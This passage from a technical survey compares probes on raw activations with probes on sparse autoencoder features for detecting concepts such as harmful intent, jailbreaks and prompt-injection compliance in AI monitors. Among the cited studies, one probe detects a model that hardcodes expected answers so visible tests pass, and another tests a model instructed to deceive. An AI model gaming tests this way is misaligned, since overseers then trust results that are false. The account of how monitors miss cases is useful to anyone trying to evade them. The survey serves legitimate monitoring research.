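To keep false alarms to 1% of such texts, the rate per token has to be about one in 100,000.

Real errors aren't independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, points out that the error rate for n chances can then lie anywhere between p, the rate for one chance, and n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller). Here that range is 0.1% to 100%. Errors that cluster affect fewer texts, but those texts may all be of one kind. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary probes gave heavy weight to isolated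 technical keywords, and so flagged harmless conversations that used them. People with a legitimate interest in a sensitive subject would get most of those false alarms.

There are three common ways to turn token values into one score. The maximum flags a text if any token is high enough, so it suits a concept that appears briefly. The mean suits a concept that appears weakly throughout. Here is how they compare on 1,000-token texts in the normal example, using pre-activations, independent tokens and a 1% false positive rate for each method:

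| Where the concept appears | Detected by maximum | Detected by mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token, mean 3 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 20 tokens, mean 3 | 89% | 33% |
| All 1,000 tokens, mean 0.3 | 4% | nearly 100% |

The maximum needs a cut-off of about 4.3 to achieve this. At θ = 2, the feature would fire somewhere in almost every harmless text, so whether it fired would not help distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, although how strongly it fired still would.

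The third option, reading only the last token, avoids repeated chances of a false alarm. It works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows both failures in probes on raw activations. The researchers set each probe's cut-off on short prompts, then tested it on very long ones. In setting the cut-offs, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Two probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. A probe that averaged within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average did much better, missing 3% of long attacks and flagging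 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for conversations that could lead to serious harm. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. The plain mean and two kinds of weighted average worked best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Even so, the best probe found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

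### How many examples does a cut-off need?

Gao reports a more extreme case, in which a probe ranked attempts well but was useless as an alarm. The probe, used to predict whether an agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output, had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts. The alarm rule grouped ten attempts at each task and used a cut-off meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks. At that cut-off, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. Other monitors in the same test had cut-offs meant to give 10% false alarms, but the actual rates were between 18.7% and 20%.

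Gao also works out how many harmless examples it takes to set a cut-off. If the cut-off is the highest score among m independent harmless examples, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. The same calculation for a 1% limit gives 299 examples. These have to be separate texts (or separate tasks, for an agent), because tokens from the same text aren't independent.

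A cut-off can be set without positive examples. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) counts how many attack-related features fire on an image and sets the threshold so that, for example, 2% of clean images exceed it. Choosing the features and measuring how many attacks the threshold misses still require examples of attacks.

### Tillman and Mossing's tests on GPT-4o

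Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested whether the firing threshold affects a trained probe. At OpenAI, they used activations from a version of GPT-4o and a TopK SAE with 512,000 features, 64 of which were active for each token. The SAE was trained on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chat. For probing, they replaced the TopK rule with a single JumpReLU threshold for all features, set so that 64 were still active per token on average. Whether a feature was active no longer depended on the other features.

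The four tasks were to detect harassment and to detect violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, to tell whether GPT-4o had answered a factual question correctly, and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

The raw probe used the last token's activation. The main feature probe took each feature's maximum over the text, then used the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes. Other versions used pre-activations, either at the last token or as a maximum over the text. A "prompted probe" added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and used the raw activation at the new last token. Tillman and Mossing also asked the model directly and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".

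Probes on activations and on pre-activations performed about equally well when they used the maximum over tokens. This fits the normal example. If a concept appears on several tokens, at least one pre-activation will probably exceed θ, and the maximum is then the same with or without the threshold. A last-token probe on activations uses only one token, and with only 64 of 512,000 features on, nearly all its inputs are zero. On film reviews, a last-token probe on pre-activations roughly matched the raw probe.

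Film reviews were also the exception to the main result, that the feature probe using the maximum did better than the raw probe. On reviews, it did worse when training examples were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise.

Prompted probes did best when there were few training examples and about as well as feature probes when there were many. Combining the two methods added little. Asking the model directly was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but all the probes could beat it given enough data. They beat it by a wide margin at spotting wrong factual answers.

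Tillman and Mossing also tested probes on types of text they weren't trained on, such as training on English and testing on other languages. They compared methods at equal accuracy on the original type. On the new type, feature probes did worse than the raw probe in two of four comparisons, while prompted probes matched or beat the raw probe in all four. They therefore recommend prompted probes where the extra computation is practical, and feature probes otherwise.

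The second recommendation is less well supported than the first. The feature probe used every token and the raw probe used only one, so the feature probe's advantage could come from the extra tokens. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the maximum of each raw coordinate across tokens, which made the raw probe worse. This was unlikely to work, because a single coordinate has no particular meaning. They didn't try a raw probe that scores every token and takes the highest score. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

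### Turning features into on/off values

Some researchers discard a feature's strength. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma Scope SAEs on three Gemma 2 models. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text, then set the sum to 1 if it was greater than 1 and to 0 otherwise. They gave all of these on/off values to a logistic regression for tasks that included detecting toxic text, jailbreaks and unsafe instructions.

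The cut-off of 1 is a second threshold on top of θ, and its effect depends on θ. If a feature's θ is above 1, a single firing is enough to pass the cut-off, so the value shows whether the feature fired anywhere in the text. If θ is 0.1, passing the cut-off may take several weak firings. In both cases, a longer text is more likely to pass, so the values partly measure length.

Gallifant and colleagues compared on/off features with three baselines: word counts weighted by how rare each word is (TF-IDF), a probe on the last token's raw activations, and a probe on the 10, 20 or 50 features with the largest mean difference. Averaged over tasks, the on/off features beat TF-IDF and the raw-activation probe. They did about as well as keeping each token's 20 or 50 strongest features at full strength, and took less compute.

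The results for toxic text in five languages are less clear. Gallifant and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 for on/off features and 0.80–0.85 for the raw probe across different amounts of training data. But the two methods score almost the same in their detailed results, which cover two models at three layers each and include training on one language and testing on another. On text in its original language, both methods average 0.768 over the six combinations of model and layer. Probes on a few features had a higher average in these tests than probes on the full set, but their best scores were lower.

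The researchers also tried to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a question correctly. On/off features generally did better than the probe on raw activations, and features from the 2-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as the larger model's own. F1 was above 0.8 but fell by about 20% when they altered the context given with the question.

The raw probe again used one token while the features covered the whole text, so these comparisons have the same weakness as Tillman and Mossing's. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their toxicity results contrast with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who ran their own check on binarised features. The study by Gallifant and colleagues does support the claim that a classifier with thousands of features can lose their activation strengths without losing much accuracy, but a detector that uses one feature has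 no others to compensate for that loss.

An SAE can also learn on/off features from the start. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP block from its input. One of their ordinary features fired in the documentation of Python code when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, and in unrelated text when it was lower. A cut-off above θ would exclude the unrelated text. Forcing every feature to be 0 or 1 improved description scores on average but made the model's predictions worse when the transcoder replaced the block. It also produced some features that fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. When scores were weighted by firing frequency, the on/off version did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

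Quirke and colleagues write that their on/off features were worse for probing until they fine-tuned the transcoders, but in their table the on/off features do better at three of four layers both before and after fine-tuning. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different training method, reports no significant loss of reconstruction accuracy compared with its baselines. Any loss in performance from using on/off features therefore seems to depend on how they are trained.

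### When to keep, move or bypass the firing threshold

A feature's own threshold, θ, can serve as the detector's cut-off when its error rates on labelled texts are acceptable for the text length and concept frequency expected in use. This is most likely when the texts are short and the concept is distinctive, such as a particular script or programming language, because few pre-activations then fall near θ. The threshold also suits a first filter if the texts it flags are then checked more carefully.

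If a feature catches enough positives but fires too often, the builder can keep using its activation but should raise the cut-off. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which detects jailbreaks, tries several rules for setting it, including the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of a feature's activations and the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. These rules separate strong firings from weak ones without testing whether the strong ones are correct. *MAxBench* (2026) instead uses labels, turning each feature into an on/off value at several percentiles and measuring how well each version correlates with the concept.

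SAEs trained with BatchTopK need a fixed threshold. *MetaSAEs* (2026) sets one for each feature, using 5 million tokens, so that the feature fires as often as it did under the batch rule. This makes the firing reproducible, but the cut-off still depends on the SAE's sparsity setting rather than on how serious the detector's errors would be.

When a feature misses too many positives, its pre-activations on the missed texts can show whether a lower cut-off would help. If they lie below θ but above those of most negatives, a probe on the pre-activation with a lower cut-off will recover many of the missed texts. No cut-off will help if they look the same as the negatives' pre-activations, which can happen when another feature absorbs the concept, as with the "starts with S" feature on "short". The detector then needs either the feature that absorbed the concept or a probe on the raw activations.

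## What does a probe lose or gain by reading features instead of activations?

A raw probe can recognise "short" as an S word even when the SAE's "starts with S" feature is off. The SAE computes its features from the activation with a mostly linear formula and discards some information. A probe on the pre-activations, the values before the firing thresholds are applied, can therefore do only part of what a raw probe can. A probe on the features themselves can also miss things a raw probe detects, but the thresholds let it draw boundaries that a linear raw probe can't.

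### Before the threshold

Let eᵢ be feature i's encoder weights and bᵢ its constant, so that its pre-activation is zᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ. A linear probe on pre-activations, with weights vᵢ and constant c, gives the score

s = Σ vᵢzᵢ + c = (Σ vᵢeᵢ) · x + (Σ vᵢbᵢ + c)

The first bracket is a list of weights as long as the activation, and the second is a single number. A raw probe with those weights and that constant would give the same score on every text. For example, suppose two features have encoder weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) and no constants, and the probe gives them weights of 2 and 1. On the activation (1, 2), the pre-activations are 1 and 3, so the score is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. The equivalent raw weights are 2×(1, 0) + 1×(1, 1) = (3, 1), which also give 3×1 + 1×2 = 5.

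A linear probe on all of a dictionary's pre-activations can usually match any linear probe on the raw activation, because the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, and some combination of its encoder directions can normally produce any raw weights. A probe on only k pre-activations is more limited, because its raw weights must combine those k features' encoder directions. Even when the probe can use every feature, training it can lead to different raw weights than training on the activation directly, because the penalty applies to the feature weights v rather than the raw weights w.

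*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes one-feature probes that read the feature's value either before or after the activation function. For a single JumpReLU feature, even a probe that reads the value after the function is equivalent to a probe on raw activations. Flagging texts where the feature's activation exceeds t gives the same result as flagging texts where eᵢ · x + bᵢ exceeds the larger of t and θ.

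### After the threshold

With several features, the equivalence breaks down. The score now includes only the features that are on:

s = Σ vᵢ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) + c, summed over the active features

The score of a probe on features is a linear function of the raw activations as long as the same features stay on. When a feature turns on or off, the equivalent raw weights change, so the score is piecewise linear. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders all have one linear piece for each set of active features. With JumpReLU, the score also jumps when a feature crosses its threshold. For example, a feature with a threshold of 0.5 and a probe weight of 3 adds 1.5 to the score as soon as it turns on.

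Suppose a model represents French and German in opposite directions along one line, like the paired properties in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The activation is 2 for a French text, −2 for a German text and 0 for an English text, and we want to detect "French or German". A linear probe on the raw activation has the score wx + b, so the English text always scores halfway between the other two and can't score below both. An SAE with a "French" feature and a "German" feature, each with a threshold of 0.5, turns the three activations into (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Adding the two features gives 2, 2 and 0, which separates the English text from the others.

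A nonlinear probe on raw activations, such as a small neural network, could also solve this. Kantamneni and colleagues included small neural networks and decision-tree ensembles among their raw-activation probes on 113 datasets, and plain logistic regression performed best most often. Nonlinear boundaries may therefore not help much on typical tasks, though the more flexible methods had little data to learn from, with at most 1,024 training examples.

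Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes curved boundaries necessary. When concepts share dimensions, a boundary that is flat in concept space can become curved in activation space. They estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them present at once, a nonlinear method could recover them all from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they show only the rough size of the gap. Recovering one concept, as a probe does, is also easier than recovering all million.

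One experiment used artificial activations, with probes trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. With the true dictionary and a search for the best feature activations on each example, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%. With up to 500 concepts, a dictionary learned by sparse coding reached 92%, against 83% for a linear probe on raw activations. But SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a search didn't help much, because the directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong.

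On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, probes averaged 95.8% accuracy using sparse coding, 95.6% using raw activations and 94.6% using a TopK SAE. The tasks didn't involve new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the largest gain. The extra flexibility of a feature probe therefore helps only if the SAE has learned a good enough dictionary.

### Information can't increase, but it can become easier to use

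An SAE calculates its features from the activation alone, so they can't contain anything about the concept that the activation doesn't. In information theory this is the data processing inequality:

I(f; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, f is the list of features, x is the activation and y is the label.

Most of the information loss happens at the threshold. The SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used on Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 pre-activations, which are normally enough to recover all 3,584 numbers in the activation exactly. After the threshold, about 408 features are on for a typical token. Their values give about 408 equations for 3,584 unknowns, and the other features show only that their pre-activations were below their thresholds. Many different activations therefore produce the same feature values.

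The inequality doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of usable information that depends on which predictors are allowed. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't decrypt it can use none of it. Under this measure, computation can create usable information, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that transforming a model's input can do this without adding anything new. In the French and German example, a linear probe can isolate the English text using the features but not using the activation. An SAE can also make information harder to use, or remove it.

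The inequality applies only when both probes use the same tokens, so it doesn't cover comparisons between a feature probe on the whole text and a raw-activation probe on the last token.

### Why the maximum over tokens favours features

Averaging over tokens doesn't favour either basis. A raw probe gives the same score whether it averages the activations first or scores each token and averages the scores:

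mean(w · xₜ) = w · mean(xₜ)

When a probe reads the maximum over a text's tokens, features can preserve a distinction that raw activations lose. Suppose each token's activation has two numbers, and the token contains a concept only when both are high. One text has the tokens (2, 0) and (0, 2), neither of which contains the concept. Another has (2, 2), which does, and (0, 0). Taking the maximum of each number separately gives (2, 2) for both texts, so no probe on the result can distinguish them. A feature that adds the two numbers and has a threshold of 3 is off on both tokens of the first text but has an activation of 4 on the first token of the second, so its maximum distinguishes the texts.

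The important difference is the order of the steps. A feature combines the numbers within each token before the maximum is taken across tokens, whereas max-pooling raw activations takes the maximum of each number first. Max-pooling raw activations also loses any concept that shows up as an unusually low value. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly for raw probes, and noted that Bricken and colleagues had used it as the baseline for their bioweapons probes.

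Taking the maximum of each raw activation across tokens can work, however. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared ways of pooling raw activations to detect environmental, social and governance topics. The maximum worked best for social and governance topics, and the last token worked best for environmental ones. Social and governance topics were harder to detect, and may have appeared as a few strong signals that the other methods diluted or missed.

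A fairer raw probe scores each token before pooling, but it also has to learn its weights for that purpose. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and used the maximum of their scores over all tokens. This was worse than using the last token alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUC for truthfulness. The study didn't test the maximum with directions fitted on all tokens, so the result shows that a last-token direction may not transfer to other positions. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns one direction to decide how much each token counts and another to score it:

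s = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), with weights aₜ = softmax(q · xₜ)

The softmax makes the token weights positive, with a sum of 1. Training fits q and v together, so the probe can find a short relevant passage without an SAE.

Taking the maximum also makes the features less sparse. In the bioweapons tests that Bricken and colleagues ran, it produced about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using the last token did. They suggest this may have helped the probe overfit their synthetic training data.

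### Why a few features might need fewer examples

Even a feature probe that loses information could do better than a raw probe when labels are scarce. A raw probe on Gemma-2-9B can fit any labels on up to 3,585 examples unless their activations are affinely dependent, so fitting 200 training examples perfectly is no evidence that the probe has found the concept.

Choosing from a dictionary can take far fewer labels. In the best case, each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, so 14 labels could identify one relevant feature among 16,384 (2¹⁴), and 20 could identify one among about a million. To choose k features out of W, the minimum is

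log₂(number of ways to choose k features from W)

For 16 features out of 16,384, the minimum is about 180 labels. With a million features it is about 276, so making the dictionary 64 times as wide raises the minimum by only about half. Real methods need more labels, because each label usually gives less information than the minimum assumes and the probe also has to fit weights.

Ng (2004) proved a version of this for logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. If a few inputs are enough to predict the label well, the number of training examples needed with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. With an L2 penalty, it grows at least linearly in the worst case, even if only one input matters. In one experiment with 100 training examples and a single relevant input, the L1 version's error stayed low as the number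 of inputs rose to 1,000, while the L2 version's error approached that of random guessing.

An L2 penalty on a probe's weights doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but an L1 penalty does. If the weights (1, 0) are rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the sum of their squares stays at 1, while the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favours the first set, which helps only if the individual inputs are meaningful. Raw coordinates mostly aren't, so an L1 penalty does little for a raw probe. An SAE learns new axes from unlabelled text, and if one of them matches the concept, the labels are needed only to identify which one.

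The worst case isn't typical, though. Ng notes that some methods that ignore the choice of axes still work well with very many inputs if the classes are far apart compared with the overall spread of the data. The classes can be this far apart when a concept is prominent in a model's activations, which may be why Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe needed only two training texts. The case for features is therefore strongest when labels are scarce and the concept makes up only a small part of the activation.

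### What the argument assumes about the dictionary

For the saving in labels to appear, four things have to be true:

- The dictionary contains the concept, or something very close to it.
- One feature or a few features are enough to represent it.
- Those features fire reliably when the concept is present, including on texts unlike the training data.
- The SAE doesn't leave the concept in the reconstruction error.

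A probe on raw activations needs none of these, but the concept must be linearly readable from the activations, and the probe needs enough examples to find the right direction.

### Is the concept in the dictionary?

The closest feature in an SAE's dictionary often matches a concept only approximately. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 36 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the first-letter task. For each SAE and letter, they considered the features that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and picked the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. They counted it as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with the letter. Only 5% of the SAE-letter pairs had a match. A probe on the raw activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations did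 contain the information.

The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and many letter features favoured tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues describe the concept the SAEs learned as roughly "the letter near the start". A probe on such a feature would need other features to correct its mistakes, which takes more labels.

Researchers also tested whether SAE features can detect a concept missing from the SAE's training data. They trained SAEs on the image model DINOv3's representations of photographs, with and without photographs of tench, a kind of fish. A single TopK feature detected tench with an F1 of 0.98 when those photographs were included, while the best combination of features reached 0.80 when they were left out. A ReLU SAE trained without them reached 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61. Features for other things can partly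 stand in for a missing concept, but they may miss many of its examples.

### How many features does a concept need?

A single ReLU feature can detect a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, the detector needs several boundaries. Zhang and colleagues combined features by requiring all of them to be active. For a surrounded concept in artificial two-dimensional data, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven. A linear probe on raw activations also has only one flat boundary, so a probe that combines several features could do better on surrounded concepts.

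On the image data, however, a linear classifier on the raw DINOv3 activations separated ten classes of photographs with an F1 of about 0.998. The best combinations of features reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. Most of these classes evidently didn't need a nonlinear boundary, and the feature combinations lost information that a linear one could use.

The two methods used labels differently, so the comparison is unequal. The linear classifier fitted a weight for every dimension, and the researchers measured its F1 on its training examples. The feature combinations used labels only to choose features, without weighting them. A logistic regression on the same features might have closed some of the gap. The data also came from an image model, so the gap may be a different size in language models.

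The number of features needed depends on the type of SAE as well as the concept. The tests covered 15 concepts, made up of ten image classes and the five possible star ratings for Yelp reviews. Among ReLU SAEs alone, the best result used more than one feature for 13 of the 15 concepts. Among ReLU and TopK SAEs together, the best result used a single TopK feature for 12 of the 15. A TopK feature can be more selective because competing features already limit where it fires.

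On language models, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved on almost all of their 113 datasets as the number of features they read rose from 1 to 512, usually smoothly. If a handful of features had fully represented each concept, the improvement should have stopped early. The extra features may have covered missing parts of the concept or picked up clues specific to the dataset. Either way, the probe needs more features than expected under the sparsity argument, and more labels to choose and weight them.

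### Do the features fire reliably?

A feature can miss examples of its concept through absorption or low sensitivity, and it can miss many more when the kind of text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire at all on the French phrase.

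Labeling more English text wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the feature was almost perfect on English. So a sparse probe can find a feature from few examples and still fail on new text if the feature represents a narrower concept than the one the builder wants to detect.

### What stays in the reconstruction error?

A raw probe's score splits exactly into a part from the SAE's reconstruction and a part from the error:

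w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

If the reconstruction error's share of the margin is large, the probe relies on something that the SAE's features don't rebuild. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this split for a probe on Qwen3-8B. The probe detects when a model cheats by writing the expected answers to visible tests into its code, which then passes those tests but fails hidden ones. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the raw activations. The reconstruction kept 1.00 of that (26%), and the other 74% was in the error.

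They then removed the features that contributed most to the probe's score. Removing the top 50 changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activations. Removing the top 100 changed 4.5% of the raw predictions. The effect on raw activations is smaller because removing features can't affect the 2.84 of the margin that lies in the reconstruction error.

The split applies to one particular direction. A new probe trained on the features could use other directions that the reconstruction preserves better, so it could detect more than 26% of the cheating. A more direct test is to train a probe on the reconstruction, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues tried giving probes the reconstruction error as an extra input.

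The loss also varies between cases. Tiwari and colleagues' main experiments used a probe for whether a statement is true, on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing 16 of the SAE's 16,384 features shifted the probe's score on the raw activations by about 40%, so the features had captured a substantial part of what the probe measured. The two cases differ in model, SAE and concept, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

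### Using features to inspect a raw probe

A probe trained on raw activations can still be analyzed with an SAE to see which features it relies on. Within the SAE's reconstruction, feature i contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the probe's score, where fᵢ is the feature's activation, w is the probe's weight vector, and dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. Tiwari and colleagues show that ranking features by w · dᵢ alone is a mistake, because a feature whose direction closely matches the probe may rarely fire. Only 3 of the top 16 features by w · dᵢ remained in the top 16 when the ranking also accounted for activations.

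The choice of ranking also affected how often removing features changed the model's answers. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. Removing the 16 features chosen using their activations changed its answer on 17.6% of statements, compared with 6.1% for the 16 chosen by direction and 0.8% for random features. A probe's closest features can therefore be good indicators of a concept without much influence on the model's answer.

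The explanation can also depend on how the probe was trained, even when training accuracy barely changes. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 30 features with the largest weights in an unpenalised logistic regression probe against the top 30 in penalised ones. The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) fell from 0.62 with a weak penalty to 0.07 with a strong one, while training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%.

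## Which kind of probe detects concepts better in direct tests?

Probes on raw activations have matched or beaten probes on sparse autoencoder features in most direct comparisons, though often by small margins. Some teams found the opposite, including Tillman and Mossing, who gave their feature probe more tokens than their raw-activation probe.

The largest comparison began with a two-week project whose result favoured SAE features. In a post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels argued that probing might be a real use for SAEs. They later added a note calling their results "substantially more negative".

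### A test on 113 datasets

The full study by Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as deciding whether a place is in Manhattan or whether a piece of code is Python, to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers ran every text through Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20, the layer where methods using raw activations did best.

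They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most (PCA)
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the training texts with the most similar activations
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The feature probes were L1-regularised logistic regressions trained on 16 or 128 features from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. In early trials, an SAE's width hardly mattered but a higher L0 gave better probes, so the researchers used the highest L0 available at each of three widths. They made this choice using test scores, which slightly favours the feature probes.

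With this many candidates, choosing the best probe by its test score would be misleading, because the best of several equally good probes always looks better than a typical one. The researchers therefore used a method they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the raw method with the highest AUC on held-out validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They then added the feature probes to the candidates and chose again. The change in test AUC measures the gain from having feature probes available.

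Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while a feature probe has 0.91 and 0.87. If the feature probe is added to the candidates, it is chosen for its higher validation AUC, and the test AUC falls by 0.02. If its validation AUC had been 0.88, logistic regression would still have been chosen and the test AUC would not have changed.

With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, this procedure chose a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding several feature probes at once gives more chances for one to be chosen because of a lucky validation score, but the raw methods also did better when the researchers compared only the best feature probe with the best raw one.

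A repeat of the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B again showed no significant advantage for features, though feature probes did clearly better on a few datasets. The SAE in that test had an L0 of only 55, which may have made the feature probes worse. In a separate test of eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

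The researchers had expected features to help in harder conditions, so they separately varied the number of training examples (from 2 to 1,024), the share of positives (from 5% to 95%) and the share of wrong labels (from 0% to 50%).

Adding feature probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any number of examples or share of positives, even though the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets. With very few examples, many probes had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of features. The procedure therefore often chose feature probes in the setting where they should have saved the most labels, but the test AUC still didn't improve.

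To test probes trained on wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression on raw activations directly with a single probe on 128 sparse autoencoder features. They used a different test here because the validation labels were wrong too. The feature probe did better on many individual datasets but worse on average.

These results are evidence against the argument that feature probes need fewer labels, but the averages can't show whether the argument failed because of the SAEs or the concepts.

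### Testing on different kinds of text

The researchers tested the probes under distribution shift using eight datasets. They translated three into other languages and altered three about historical figures, for example by substituting cartoon characters. For the other two, they used existing, harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. They trained the probes on the original texts and tested them on 300 shifted ones. The feature probe often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

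This comparison used an SAE with an L0 of 114 because its features already had published descriptions. The SAEs in the main tests had a higher L0, so this one may have put the feature probe at a disadvantage.

The feature probe might have relied on features that matched the concept only by coincidence in the training data. To check this, the researchers took the eight features with the largest mean differences on three of the datasets. One language model described the features, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, but didn't help with recognising politicians. The gains were much smaller than the fall in AUC caused by the shift, so coincidental features weren't the main problem.

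The other possibility was that the relevant features didn't work on the new texts. This happened with the "living room" feature, whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on the French texts. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired more strongly on the English version than on any translation.

The descriptions also did not show which features would work best in French. The feature ranked least relevant, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had an AUC of 0.648 on the French texts, slightly above the "living room" feature's 0.640. The laboratory equipment feature's description may have been wrong, or the feature may have picked up a quirk of the test set.

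### Finding faults in the datasets

Features were more helpful for checking the data. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text in a well-known dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Some of the sentences it fired on were labeled grammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the dataset's sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

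They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. A probe on that one feature, a 128-feature probe and a probe on raw activations had about the same overall accuracy. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the one-feature probe did best and the raw probe worst, probably because a probe with one feature can't easily learn the errors. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the one-feature probe must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

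The raw probe could reveal the faulty labels too. When it was most confident that a sentence labelled "grammatical" was ungrammatical, the label was usually wrong. On a dataset of human and AI text, the best SAE feature fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A raw probe could have revealed this too, since it scored punctuation highest when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

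Some of these faults are in the benchmark itself. On three datasets of news topics, a single feature that apparently tracked text length had an AUC of about 0.99, so any probe can do well on them without detecting the topic.

### Reading the whole text

Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for features in their bioweapons classifiers, which used each feature's maximum over the prompt. To see whether reading more tokens explained this, Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often feature probes beat raw ones under three conditions:

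| Feature probe reads | Raw probe reads | Feature probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or all tokens with an attention probe, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The detailed results cover 46 datasets, so these rates correspond to one, nine and four wins. Only a few datasets therefore account for both the apparent success of pooled features and the partial loss of that success.

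On the Manhattan dataset, a raw probe on the last token had an AUC of 0.780, the best feature probe 0.805 and the attention probe 0.872. On a dataset of happy tweets, the AUCs were 0.787, 0.853 and 0.851, respectively. In both cases, if the feature probe had been compared only with the last-token probe, features would have seemed better largely because the feature probe read more of the text.

The researchers also tried Gallifant and colleagues' method of turning pooled features into on/off values. It made the feature probes worse.

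### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

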